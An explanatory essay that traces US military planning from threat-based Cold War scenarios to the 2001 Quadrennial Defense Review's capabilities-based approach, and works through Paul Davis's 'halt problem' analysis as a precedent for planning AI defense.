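# Capabilities-Based and Threat-Based Military Planning as a Precedent for AI Defense

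## Planning against a named enemy, 1961 to 2000

Capabilities-based planning is a way of deciding what armed forces to build when nobody knows for certain whom they will fight. Planners look for forces that would suit a wide range of challenges and choose among the options within a budget. The US Department of Defense made this approach official policy in 2001. Until then, the department had mostly practiced threat-based planning, which means building forces to fight one or a few named enemies in specified wars.

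Any defender has to decide whether to prepare for particular enemies, which is threat-based planning, or for what any enemy might be able to do, which is capabilities-based planning. Planners who prepare for a particular enemy can count its tanks, simulate a war against it and say when the defense is strong enough. But that defense may be inadequate if somebody else attacks, or if the expected enemy attacks in an unexpected way. Preparing for whatever an enemy might do covers more of those cases, but the list of things an enemy might do has no obvious end, so the cost has no obvious limit.

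People who work on AI defense face the same question. AI defense means protecting society from harm done with AI or by AI systems (the armed forces' own use of AI is a separate subject). Its planners have to spend money now against attackers they cannot list, who might include a state, one person with a downloaded model, or an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The harm could be a cyberattack, an engineered disease or something nobody has yet described. The Pentagon worked on a roughly similar problem for decades, with enormous sums at stake, and left a long public record of methods, official reviews and complaints. That record makes the military case worth consulting, even though an army has little else in common with a public health agency or a software company.

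### Terms

Force planning means deciding years ahead how many divisions, ships and aircraft a country will need, and of what kinds. The National Defense Panel noted in *Transforming Defense* (1997) that even fast-tracked weapons often take ten years or more to reach forces in the field. A defense secretary must therefore fight any war mostly with weapons that earlier secretaries ordered.

Planners distinguish an enemy's capability, which is what it could do with the forces it has or could build, from its intent, which is what its leaders mean to do. Capability is usually easier to observe, because factories and missile tests leave traces, and it changes slowly, whereas leaders can hide their intent and change it overnight. But capability alone is a poor guide to danger. France has nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, yet American planners do not build forces against France.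 Confusingly, the capabilities in "capabilities-based planning" are chiefly the defender's own, such as the ability to move a brigade across an ocean in two weeks.

A bounding threat is a single enemy so demanding that planners assume forces able to meet it can also meet every lesser one. Planners quantify that enemy with a point scenario, a fully specified war that sets out who attacks, where, after how much warning, on what day each side mobilizes, and with which units. The force-sizing construct is the official rule for how many wars and missions the armed forces must be large enough to handle at once. Frank Hoffman (2025), drawing on four decades in Pentagon planning, argued in *The Next National Defense Strategy* that such rules help officials judge the risk in a given force but easily turn into slogans that ignore the budget. The rules also do not bind a president, who can order two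 small wars with a force designed for one big one.

The standard definition of capabilities-based planning comes from Paul Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Davis was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. He defined it as planning, under uncertainty, to provide capabilities suitable for a wide range of challenges and circumstances while working within an economic framework. The economic framework matters as much as the uncertainty, because a defender with unlimited money could prepare for everything and would not need a planning method.

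Davis also thought the usual contrast with threat-based planning was misleading. Capabilities-based planners study threats too, and nobody seriously proposed to spend nearly $400 billion a year insuring against the abstract possibility of a threat arising somewhere. They try to stop depending on one bounding threat, written down as one or two point scenarios. Much of the later dispute over the method was about whether the Pentagon had kept to this narrower claim.

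### The Soviet Union as bounding threat

Starting under Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, the department taught its planners the bounding threat as their core idea. The enemy was the Soviet Union, and central Europe was the main theater for conventional war. Planners derived their requirements from one or two point scenarios and expected the resulting forces to cope with whatever else came up.

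Davis called this a trick, a shortcut that served reasonably well for many years. The secretaries who relied on it knew that presidents would send the forces to places that no scenario mentioned. In his account, the shortcut worked because the Soviet Union was immense and challenged the United States all over the world, on land, at sea, in the air and in space. To match it, the United States needed nearly every kind of military unit and the ability to move it nearly anywhere. Planners therefore didn't need a wide set of scenarios to arrive at a force that would be of some use in most smaller wars.

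Vietnam casts some doubt on the judgment that the shortcut served well. The American army was equipped to stop tank divisions in Germany, and guerrilla war was not a lesser version of that task. Davis's comparison of threats helps explain why. He scored the Soviet Union, "rogue states" and terrorists on several dimensions, including the size and effectiveness of their forces, the warning they would give, their incentives to start a war or use weapons of mass destruction, and their predictability. The Soviet Union was the worst case on size and effectiveness but comparatively mild on most of the others. Its leaders avoided risk and had no interest in nuclear war, American analysts probably understood its war plans reasonably well, and an attack would likely have come with warning. A small group that attacks without warning is harder to deal with on those counts. A bounding threat therefore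 covers other threats only on the dimensions where it is the most extreme.

### Capability planning before 2001

The Pentagon planned its large forces around Soviet scenarios, but some parts of it had long planned differently. Davis collected several cases that show what a written capability requirement looks like.

The earliest is Strat-X, a study of future nuclear forces that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, finished in 1967. Its analysts considered nuclear-war scenarios and sketched many specific weapons, but they reduced the requirement for retaliation to a single measure, "arriving reentry vehicles", meaning warheads that reach their targets. A warhead arrives only if its launcher survives the enemy's first strike and works properly, and the "bus" that releases the warheads in space works. The warhead itself must also work, get through the defenses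 and escape the blast of friendly warheads exploding nearby. If these six conditions are independent, the expected number of arrivals is the number of warheads multiplied by the six probabilities. With illustrative figures of 1,000 warheads and a 90 percent chance at every step, about 530 would arrive. Planners could use the measure to compare a submarine missile with a silo missile without first agreeing on how the war would begin.

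Strat-X gave no special weight to accuracy or explosive power, because analysis had shown that almost any warhead under consideration would destroy the great majority of the targets. This reasoning helped push the United States toward missiles that each carried several small warheads. Strat-X's measure held across many scenarios, but only against Soviet targets. William Schultis, at the same institute, showed that a Soviet planner working on the same problem would have reached a different answer, because many key American targets lay in areas that very large weapons could attack efficiently.

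In the 1970s, Pentagon analysts concluded that NATO's worst weakness was a lack of reserves to back up its front line. They set a goal of having ten American divisions ready to fight in Europe within ten days of the order to mobilize. They based the ten-day deadline on estimates of how fast each side could mobilize and on a sense of what was possible. The goal did not specify where the attack would fall. It led the Army, after some resistance, to store duplicate sets of equipment in Europe so that soldiers could fly over and pick them up. The Secretary of Defense also used the goal to check progress.

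Military transport is the purest example. Planners understood that the same aircraft and ships would serve in many different circumstances, so they stated the requirement in ton-miles per day. A fleet that moves 1,000 tons over 5,000 miles in a day provides five million ton-miles. Planners still used worst-case scenarios to help decide how much transport was enough, but they did not tune the fleet to any one scenario. Transport suited this approach unusually well because almost every war requires it and the enemy's identity hardly affects what a cargo aircraft must do.

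The 1979 study of the Persian Gulf, which became known as the Wolfowitz report, is the most instructive of the cases. Davis was its lead author, and it followed a National Security Council finding that American planning had a gap in the region. The study estimated how soon different forces could reach the Gulf: light units in the first days, Marine brigades by about the tenth day, and heavier forces by sea within a month to six weeks. The resulting programs included ships that were preloaded with equipment for three Marine brigades and could sail anywhere in the world, and a rapid deployment headquarters that grew into US Central Command.

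The study was meant to use particular scenarios only as examples. In 1979, the example used in briefings was a future Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the example became the defense of Iran, and much of the later work treated that as the war to plan for. *Threats or Capabilities?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) recounts that Dick Cheney and the senators at his confirmation hearing as Secretary of Defense in March 1989 discussed possible threats, and no one mentioned Iraq. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the ships and the headquarters were there when Cheney needed them. The article presents the omission of Iraq as a classic failure of forecasting. It looks more like a failure of attention, since a Pentagon study had used the same invasion as its example a decade earlier.

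These cases establish that capabilities-based planning was feasible. They are not evidence of how often it succeeds, because Davis chose them to show that it was not new, and he was involved in one of them. In each case, planners found a single measurable output and used some knowledge of the enemy to decide how much of that output to buy.

### Two wars in place of one

When the Soviet bloc broke up, the Pentagon lost its bounding threat. Its first response was the Base Force, which Cheney and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worked out in 1989 and 1990. According to *Quadrennial Defense Review 2001* (Schrader, Lewis and Brown, 2003), Cheney and Powell intended it as the minimum that the new strategy required, and warned against deeper cuts until all the dangers of the Cold War had clearly gone. *Two at a Time* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993) puts the force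 at twelve active Army divisions, twelve aircraft carriers and 26.5 fighter wings.

The Clinton administration wanted something cheaper. Les Aspin, its first Secretary of Defense, announced a large budget cut in March 1993, before a "Bottom-Up Review" had worked out what forces the remaining money would support. *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) described how the Joint Staff spent that summer trying to reconcile the forces with the budget and had not found a solution when the report appeared in October. One option was "win-hold-win", which meant winning one regional war while holding off the enemy in a second until forces came free. Critics renamed it "win-lose-lose", and in June Aspin dropped it and announced that American forces must be able to win two major regional conflicts nearly simultaneously. The planning cases were an Iraqi attack in the Gulf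 and a North Korean attack on South Korea.

Aspin (1993), in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, gave two reasons for the two-war rule. The first was that if the United States could fight only one war at a time, a second aggressor might be tempted to attack while American forces were busy with the first. Hoffman, a critic of the rule, still regards that concern as real. The second was insurance against a future adversary that could be larger or more inventive than expected, or could bring allies, since a force sized for two wars would have capacity to spare. This second reason is about uncertainty and has little to do with Iraq or North Korea, which Aspin was using as stand-ins for enemies he could not name.

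Davis therefore saw the two-war rule as a way to keep using the old shortcut. In 1990 Powell had suggested that planners use two generic wars, one "East" and one "West", with no country attached. Aspin rejected these as too abstract. His report warned against reading its scenarios too literally, but planners soon treated the pair as a new bounding threat. During the 1990s they assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than seemed likely to exist, to make the scenarios demanding enough. By then they were adjusting the scenarios to support a force of roughly the size they already thought necessary, rather than to describe a real enemy.

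GAO's *Bottom-Up Review* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the department judged it prudent to prepare for two wars, determined the forces, improvements and funding they called for, and used the results to build its fiscal 1995 budget. Planners continued to assume that forces built for large wars could handle smaller operations, and Aspin expected peacekeeping and humanitarian missions to draw on the forces maintained for those wars. This reflected a belief that a force able to fight two wars like the one against Iraq in 1991 could deal with the full range of challenges. A 2001 volume from the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute described that belief as one of the most important elements of American strategy in the preceding decade.

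Experience contradicted that belief fairly quickly. By 1997, as Schrader and colleagues reported, the services and the Joint Staff were making clear that the growing number of peacekeeping and other small operations was causing serious problems. Those operations wore out units in a way that the two hypothetical wars did not reflect, and used up money meant for new equipment. This resembles the point about Vietnam, in that planning for a large war does not cover the different demands that frequent small missions place on a force.

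Congress had meanwhile ordered a regular review. The first Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR), in 1997, kept the two-war requirement, trimmed the forces slightly and left spending about where it was. *A Military Strategy That Doesn't Add Up* (1997), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, criticized the Pentagon for going ahead with three new fighter jets when no other country could compete with the United States in the air. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had cosponsored the law that required the review, called the result "salami-slicing". RAND's interviews with the service staffs help explain why so little changed. The staffs had seen little hope of gain in the review and a high risk of loss, so they tried to limit the damage. The Army had feared losing two divisions and was content to keep them. The Navy and Marines used current operations to argue for the fleet they had. Only the Air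 Force complained much, because it had hoped for war plans that gave air power a larger role.

The same law set up the National Defense Panel, an outside group of experts, to look further ahead. The panel reported in December 1997 that the two-war rule was a way of sizing forces and should not be treated as a strategy. It feared that the rule "may have become a force-protection mechanism", meaning a way to justify existing forces. The department was devoting a large share of its resources to the unlikely case of two major wars at almost the same time, and the panel wanted some of that money spent on longer-term risks. It named attacks on information systems, weapons of mass destruction used against civilians, fighting in space, and wars in which the United States had no bases nearby. The panel argued that planners could identify future challenges even though they could not identify the threats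 precisely.

The panel granted that the two-war rule had been useful for deciding what to keep after the Cold War, and to some degree still was. It also thought that existing forces, with allied help, could handle both Iraq and North Korea. The Project on Defense Alternatives, in *The QDR Page*, pointed out that the panel was reluctant to call explicitly for force cuts and so could not offer the country a cheaper defense.

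The interviews with the service staffs and the padding of the Iraqi and North Korean armies fit the charge of self-protection well. The Congressional Research Service, in *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* (2010), judged that the Base Force and the Bottom-Up Review had mainly provided a rationale for not dismantling American forces, and had argued for what was essentially a smaller version of the Cold War military. A more innocent reading is also possible, since troops were busy in the Balkans and a government that expects surprises has good reason to keep a large and varied force. The two-war rule gave no way to tell the two motives apart, because officials who wanted a hedge against the unknown and officials who wanted to save a division could both point to the same pair of wars.

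### The missile commission of 1998

The most direct attempt before 2001 to plan from what an enemy could do came from a commission outside the Pentagon's force planners. Congress had set up the nine-member body, chaired by former Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld, to assess the ballistic missile threat to the United States. In its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (July 1998), the Rumsfeld Commission unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

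The commissioners asked what was known about each country's program, what was not known, and whether a power intent on threatening the United States could buy or steal the technology it needed and run its program so as to leave the shortest possible interval between discovery and deployment. For the third question, they assumed hostile intent and considered only what would then be possible. They examined how much a country still had to do before its first long-range test flight and which routes were open to it, whereas intelligence analysts had been measuring how far a program had come from a known starting point. They looked at inputs such as foreign help, the pace of construction and how much a government would sacrifice for secrecy, and they accepted that this meant extrapolating beyond what the evidence firmly supported.

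They had a respectable argument for doing so. The commissioners found that where analysts had stuck to what was certain, their estimates had lagged the real state of important programs by two to eight years and had sometimes missed a program altogether. For example, American and Russian experience had led analysts to expect that any country would run a regular series of tests before deploying a missile, but North Korea deployed its No Dong missile after what appeared to be a single successful flight. North Korea did not need to meet American standards of reliability, so analysts could learn little about its schedule from the American pattern of development.

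Six weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket that failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commission look prescient. In *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (2003), Greg Thielmann found that five years after the forecast, none of the emerging missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. He objected more to the method of the next official intelligence estimate, in 1999, which gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was "likely to" happen. It also counted a missile as a threat from its first test flight, whereas earlier estimates had waited until it was deployed. Readers had to search the text to learn that some of the alarming cases were not predictions. Thielmann thought the commission's report helped to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and drew money toward defenses against intercontinental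 missiles when shorter-range missiles were the more urgent problem.

North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. The test supports the commission's view of what such a country could eventually build, but weakens the impression of urgency that the commission left. The five-year figure is nearly impossible to check because the five years began with a decision that outsiders could not date. Thielmann's objection to the method still holds after the later tests. Asking what an enemy could do is a good way to find dangers that analysts have overlooked, but it doesn't help them rank those dangers, which anyone with a limited budget has to do.

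Rumsfeld returned to the Pentagon as Secretary of Defense in January 2001. His deputy was Paul Wolfowitz, who had served on the missile commission and for whom the 1979 Gulf study was named. In the Quadrennial Defense Review due that September, Rumsfeld told planners to focus less on who an adversary might be than on how it might fight.

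## What the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review changed

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) stated that the United States could not know with confidence which country, group of countries or non-state group would threaten it decades later. It argued that planners could still anticipate the capabilities such an enemy might use to coerce its neighbors, keep American forces away or attack the United States directly. Rumsfeld therefore wanted them to start with how an enemy might fight, rather than who it would be or where the war would take place.

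The reasoning is plausible because many governments can buy the same weapons, and a defense against anti-ship missiles is useful whoever fires them. The planners expected future enemies to have ballistic and cruise missiles, advanced mines, quiet diesel submarines and the means to attack computer networks. But they conceded that the United States was unlikely to predict accurately how quickly its adversaries would acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction. They claimed to foresee the kinds of weapons without knowing the dates or quantities, which a budget depends on.

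The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review still discussed possible enemies. It said that Russia posed no large-scale conventional threat to NATO, and that a military competitor "with a formidable resource base" might emerge in Asia. The planners did not name the competitor, but the description fits China better than any other country. They also told the Navy to keep more aircraft carriers in the western Pacific.

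### Whose capabilities?

The word "capabilities" changes meaning within the paragraph that introduces the new approach. It first refers to what an enemy might use, and two sentences later to what American forces will need to deter and defeat that enemy. By the end of the paragraph, it refers to opportunities, such as remote sensing and long-range precision strike, that could give the United States an advantage over time.

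The two meanings of "capabilities", what an enemy could do and what the United States needs in response, are reasonably compatible, since a planner can study the first to work out the second. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the policy that way in 2009. A senior defense official had used both meanings in a June 2001 interview, which Garamone (2001) reported for the Pentagon's news service in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*. The official said that planners could forecast what threats would be capable of, and that the country should focus on "the capabilities we need" instead of particular enemies or scenarios.

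A service that justifies a weapon by an enemy's capability has to show that somebody could plausibly field that capability, and intelligence analysts can dispute the claim. If the service instead looks for opportunities that American technology makes possible, the analysts have much less to dispute. The planners even considered it risky to pass up a new technology for lack of a current threat, because introducing it early would bring a temporary advantage and might discourage rivals from competing. On that view, the absence of an enemy is no longer enough reason to cancel a program.

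The ambiguity mattered later because people who argued about capabilities-based planning often meant different things by it. Davis's definition concerns the defender's own capabilities. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy*, a 2015 USNI News essay, attacked a plan to deal with "a collection of enemy capabilities" and called it intellectually lazy because it spared planners the work of studying a real adversary. The 2001 text allowed planners to work from a list of enemy weapons or from a list of American technologies. The essay's complaint has some force against the first approach and more against the second.

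### The attacks of September 11

The report is dated September 30, 2001, the legal deadline. USNI News mistakenly placed its release days before the September 11 attacks, which makes the passages on terrorism look like a published prediction. Rumsfeld wrote in the foreword that he and his staff had "largely completed" the review before the attacks. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002) supports his account. Officials had a draft on September 11 in which they had already recognized that homeland defense needed more attention. They later added references to the attacks and to the need for more study of their implications. The official who spoke in June had also mentioned terrorism as an American vulnerability, along with ballistic missiles, cyberwarfare and efforts to keep American forces out of a region.

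Rumsfeld went further, writing that the attacks confirmed the review's direction in important ways, including its emphasis on homeland defense, on surprise, and on the need for a capabilities-based strategy. He was justified in claiming this about homeland defense and surprise, since he and his staff had raised both before the attacks.

The September 11 attacks are weaker evidence for the capabilities-based approach. The approach rests on the premise that planners cannot know the enemy but can anticipate the enemy's methods, and the attacks were closer to the reverse. The US government knew al-Qaeda well, because the group had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a Navy destroyer in 2000, but the armed forces had not prepared for hijacked airliners used as missiles. The planners partly admitted this when they wrote that some future means of attack, like those used on September 11, might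 come as a surprise. But in another chapter they maintained that the types of military capabilities future enemies would use "can be identified and understood".

The September 11 attacks may not count against the approach, since its premise was about enemies decades away and nobody in 1981 could have named al-Qaeda. But in that case they don't confirm it either. *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (Garamone, 2001) reports a senior official telling reporters it was no surprise that the enemy had struck in a way conventional forces were not designed to stop. Most attacks by a weak enemy on a strong one fit that description, so the official's point hardly tests a planning method.

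The planners had assumed that the United States could safely accept some risk in its current forces while it developed future ones. *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict* (Larson, Eaton and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the Army, judged that the September 11 attacks essentially shattered this assumption. The department stopped considering cuts to the force and gave the wars in Afghanistan and later Iraq priority over developing new kinds of forces.

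### A new rule for sizing the force

The new force-sizing construct replaced the pair of wars against Iraq and North Korea with a list of four tasks.

The review put defending the United States first. The armed forces had to protect the population, the territory and critical defense-related infrastructure from outside attack, provide air and missile defense, and help civilian authorities after disasters. The Department of Defense called this a return to its primary mission but did not say how many units this would require.

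The armed forces also had to "deter forward", which meant keeping suitable forces in Europe, in Northeast Asia, along the East Asian coast from south of Japan to the Bay of Bengal, and in the Middle East and Southwest Asia. Planners hoped these forces would eventually be able to defeat an attack swiftly with only modest reinforcement. That would free reinforcement units in the United States for other work.

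The clause on major wars required forces that could swiftly defeat attacks in any two theaters at overlapping times. In one theater, the president could order a decisive victory, which might include changing the enemy's government or occupying its territory. In the other, American forces would defeat the attack and destroy the enemy's ability to launch another, without having to take over the country.

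The last task was a limited number of smaller operations, such as peacekeeping. For the long-standing ones, the department promised to keep a "rotational base", meaning enough units that some could serve abroad while others recovered and trained. The promise responded to the services' complaint in the 1990s that small operations were wearing out forces sized for two large wars. Between late 1994 and the end of 2000, reservists' work for the department rose from 8 million to 12 million days a year. Before that period, the department had not collected joint figures on how many people it had deployed.

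The construct became known as "1-4-2-1", for one homeland, four regions, two wars and one decisive victory. The nickname left out small operations, which had caused much of the trouble. Larson and colleagues found that the planners had not fully worked out how many troops the decisive victory would need. Officials do not seem to have agreed on what such a victory meant. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War* (2001), they compared a decisive defeat to the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but did not occupy Iraq. The published text, however, included occupation, which can tie down a large army for years. In January 2004, with American troops occupying Iraq, Rumsfeld approved an emergency increase of 30,000 soldiers in the active Army.

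### What stayed the same

The review therefore kept planning for two overlapping wars. The Department of Defense said that it was "changing the concept altogether", but in the same passage it denied that it was giving up planning for two conflicts in order to plan for fewer. The real changes were that the two wars could now happen anywhere and that only one had to end in the enemy's complete defeat.

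The review left the forces almost unchanged. The department kept ten active Army divisions, twelve aircraft carriers and 112 bombers as its starting point. *Defense Department Sends Strategy Review to Congress* (Kellerhals, 2001) reported totals of 1.4 million people on active duty and 1.3 million in the reserves, with no substantial change in structure. The department judged that this force could carry out the new strategy at moderate risk, although some combinations of wars and smaller operations would raise the risk to high. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with the moderate rating but wanted considerably more analysis to confirm it.

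His caution was justified, because the analysis had been hurried. Rumsfeld had spent the spring on a series of studies led by outside experts, and he approved the instructions for the review only on June 22. The study teams had until July 11 to deliver their final results. Although the department had announced that it would stop planning around particular wars, GAO found that the team working on forces relied mainly on existing war plans and military judgment and made little use of computer simulation. The team looked at near-term needs and major combat units, and left out the support units that Shelton had identified as carrying the highest risk.

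September 11 also helped preserve the size of the force. Wolfowitz told the Senate Armed Services Committee on October 4 that the department had been looking for savings in manpower and equipment, and had dropped the search as "meaningless" after the attacks. It is unclear how much difference the attacks made, since the official who spoke in June had already expected the force to stay about the same size.

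### Six goals for transformation

Rumsfeld wanted to change what the forces could do more than how many there were. "Transformation" was the department's word for adopting new technologies, organizations and ways of fighting that would make older methods obsolete. It set six goals:

- Protect the American homeland, allies and forces abroad, and defeat weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them.
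- Keep information systems working under attack, and conduct information operations against enemies.
- Send forces to distant regions and sustain them there, even when an enemy uses missiles, mines or submarines to keep them out.
- Deny enemies any safe refuge, by watching and tracking mobile and fixed targets continuously and striking them quickly with precision weapons.
- Make space systems more capable and harder to destroy.
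- Link the services' command, communications and intelligence systems so that they share one picture of the battlefield.

The National Defense Panel had warned of much of this in 1997. The department now made these concerns official policy, told each service to write a "roadmap" with a timetable for meeting the goals, and created an office under Rumsfeld to evaluate the services' progress.

The department defined the six goals as outputs, as a capability requirement should, but did not specify how much of each output was enough. For "persistent surveillance", it did not say how many targets the forces had to track, or over how large an area. Nobody could therefore check whether the forces had met that goal, as they could check whether the Army had met its 1970s ten-day deadline for reinforcing Europe. A service could connect almost any program it already wanted to at least one of the goals.

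### Four kinds of risk

During the 1990s, planners had concentrated on operational risk, which is the chance that the forces will fail in a war or other operation in the near future. The department now proposed to weigh it against three other kinds of risk. Force management risk is the chance of overworking people and equipment until the people leave and the equipment breaks down. Future challenges risk is the chance of facing a later enemy without the necessary weapons or methods because nobody invested in them in time. Institutional risk is the chance that poor management wastes money. As an example, the department said that at the 2001 rate it would replace its buildings once every 192 years, whereas private companies replaced theirs about every 57 years.

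The official interviewed in June wanted to consider these risks together "so they can compete with one another". According to Shelton's figures, for example, the department was spending about $60 billion a year on new equipment, and some estimates held that maintaining the existing force would take $100 billion to $110 billion. Taking the difference from the operating budget would leave the forces less prepared for a war in the near future, but not spending it would leave a later secretary with worn-out aircraft.

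The framework made this choice visible but gave no way to settle it. It had no common unit for comparing risks such as the loss of experienced sergeants and a five-year delay in missile defense, and the department was still developing the performance measures it had promised. Larson and colleagues considered the framework a powerful way to think about risk but thought the department never fully put it into operation, during the review or afterwards.

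### How Washington received it

Officials said the lack of detail was deliberate. One told Garamone that they had been instructed to avoid a "budget-driven or platform-dominated look" at the forces (a platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle). Rumsfeld and President George W. Bush had wanted a strategic perspective first and decisions about particular programs later. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the report avoided disputed weapons such as the F-22 fighter and the Crusader artillery vehicle.

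The service chiefs had little reason to object. General John Jumper, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the report "talks a lot about what the Air Force does anyway" and was glad the review had not become an exercise in cutting forces. Larson and colleagues reported that the Army considered the outcome a qualified success because it had avoided large cuts. These reactions are hard to reconcile with Rumsfeld's wish for something other than a "warmed-over status quo".

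Defense specialists widely praised the review's attention to future enemies' capabilities, but Congress was less satisfied. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told Wolfowitz that the review seemed to him "full of decisions deferred". Wolfowitz replied that program changes would begin to appear in the fiscal 2003 budget request. He also argued that transforming only 10 or 20 percent of the force's capabilities would radically change the whole force, because the transformed part would make the older forces more effective.

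GAO reached much the same view as Levin a year later, as Government Executive reported in *Pentagon’s quadrennial review found lacking* (2002). GAO credited Rumsfeld with close personal involvement and a new strategy that went beyond the two-war scenario, but found few specific decisions about forces or weapons. Schrader and colleagues, who had supported the Joint Staff during the review, likewise thought the review was useful for describing the capabilities the forces needed but ineffective at proposing solutions to the shortfalls. The department had deferred more than 30 subjects to later studies, including the role of the reserves, who made up nearly half of its uniformed strength.

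## How capabilities-based planning works, step by step

The 2001 review told planners to build forces around capabilities but left them to work out which capabilities to buy. In April 2002, Davis published a procedure for choosing them, in the monograph that also contains the standard definition of capabilities-based planning. He wrote the monograph for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and offered the procedure as one possible approach, because people still disagreed about how to carry out the new policy.

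Capabilities-based planners list the conflicts that might occur, pick a few especially hard missions and work out what each depends on. They then test different forces against many versions of each mission and choose among those forces within a budget. Davis likened this to engineering design. Airliner designers do not know which routes a plane will fly, so they work to a performance envelope, the range of conditions and loads that the plane must handle. Designers still study particular uses, since one who has thought about deserts is more likely to build a helicopter whose blades survive dust storms.

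### From possible wars to missions

Planners begin by listing plausible conflicts, each with little more than a name. Davis's example had 15 entries and covered only forces sent abroad. It included the familiar Iraqi and North Korean invasions, a Russian attack on the Baltic states, an American invasion to change a regime, and a campaign against drug lords in Latin America. Some entries named no country, so planners could discuss a kind of war without labeling anyone an enemy. Davis thought the list did little more than widen the planners' imagination. An entry such as "China attacks Taiwan" leaves out most of what would decide the outcome, including how much warning the defenders get and which bases they can use.

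Planners draw a short set of "operational challenges" from this list, missions that a future commander might have to carry out. Davis chose seven, among them halting an invading army almost immediately, destroying vehicles that carry missiles with mass-casualty weapons, stopping a massacre in a small conflict, and attacking terrorist strongholds. He left out anything the services would do without direction from the Secretary of Defense, such as the Air Force winning control of the air. He also required each challenge to be a mission, which is an output, rather than an input such as more ships or more communications bandwidth.

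This is the loosest step in the procedure because no rule leads from the 15 conflicts to the seven missions. Davis said that other analysts might choose somewhat differently. The choice can also leave out important missions. Davis's list of conflicts included invading a country to change its regime, but none of his seven missions was governing the country afterwards, which became the hard part in Iraq a year later.

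Planners next split each mission into its essential components. To halt an invasion early, American forces must deploy with their supplies, set up command and surveillance, suppress or avoid the enemy's air defenses, and attack the advancing columns. All four have to work, so if they are independent, their chances of success multiply, as in Strat-X. If each had a 90 percent chance, the mission would succeed only about two times in three. Within a component, one of several methods may be enough. For example, pilots can deal with air defenses by destroying them, flying stealthy aircraft, or firing from a distance. Davis left the choice of method open because earlier attempts to manage by targets had often prescribed methods too tightly.

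The breakdown also lets planners measure progress. They can time how long a headquarters takes to assemble its staff and connect its surveillance, and see whether it is getting faster. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometers a day. If the goal is to stop it within 100 kilometers, about the depth of Kuwait, the defenders have 1 to 2.5 days. A headquarters that takes a week to set up will be too late, however good it eventually becomes.

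### Halting an invasion

The early halt was also Davis's main example of how to test forces when the circumstances are unknown. Analysts had been working on it for years. Davis and Carrillo (1997), in *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*, had already run a simple spreadsheet model through many tens of thousands of cases. They wanted to know how far an armored force would get before aircraft and missiles destroyed enough of its vehicles to stop it. The answer depends mainly on six quantities:

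- V, the army's average speed in kilometers per day
- Z, the number of armored vehicles the defenders must destroy before the rest halt
- T, the number of days during which air defenses keep the defenders from attacking
- k, the number of vehicles each "shooter" kills per day after that (a shooter is an F-16 fighter or its equivalent in bombers or missiles)
- A, the number of shooters present on the first day
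- R, the number of shooters that arrive on each later day

In a simplified version of the calculation, with reinforcements arriving steadily, the army halts after t days, where

k × [A(t − T) + R(t² − T²)/2] = Z

The left side is the number of vehicles killed between day T and day t. The army has covered V × t kilometers by the time it halts.

In a hypothetical case, a slow and fragile army advances 35 kilometers a day (V) and halts after losing 1,000 vehicles (Z). The defenders need one day to suppress its air defenses, so no shooters attack on the first day. They start with 100 shooters, 12 more arrive each day, and each kills four vehicles per day of attacks. An average of 118 shooters kill 472 vehicles on the second day, and an average of 130 kill 520 on the third. That makes 992, so the army halts just after the end of the third day, about 105 kilometers from where it started.

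The same defenders could instead face a fast and sturdy enemy, with V at 70 and Z at 3,000. If its air defenses hold out for five days, the enemy army covers 350 kilometers before anyone attacks it. It halts on the tenth day, after about 635 kilometers.

Davis charted results from a fuller model, and both sums agree with them fairly well. He read the chart as showing that the favorable combination just meets the 100-kilometer goal, which the simplified sum misses by five kilometers. The unfavorable result is near the top of the chart's scale, which runs to 700 kilometers.

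The table changes the three unfavorable assumptions one at a time and then together, with the defending force unchanged.

| Circumstances | Days to halt | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable case | 3.0 | 105 |
| Enemy moves twice as fast | 3.0 | 211 |
| Three times as many vehicles to destroy | 6.2 | 218 |
| Air defenses last five days | 6.5 | 227 |
| All three | 9.1 | 635 |

Each change on its own adds between 105 and 122 kilometers. An analyst who tested them separately and added up the results would expect about 445 kilometers, which is 190 too low. The changes multiply each other's effects, because a fast army gains more from every extra day. Ordinary sensitivity analysis, which varies one assumption at a time around a standard case, misses this. *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 1999) therefore recommended "exploratory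 analysis", which means testing combinations of assumptions.

All five rows could have the same name, such as "Iraq invades Kuwait". A planner who used only the favorable case would conclude that the force was nearly adequate and needed a few more aircraft. In that case, doubling the first-day shooters to 200 would cut the army's advance to about 75 kilometers, while doubling the daily reinforcements would cut it only to about 95. In the unfavorable case, the army would still advance about 540 kilometers against 200 first-day shooters. No number of aircraft could hold it below 350 kilometers, because it gets that far before the first attack. The money would do more good if it shortened the air-defense delay or slowed the army down, but a planner with one scenario might never discover this.

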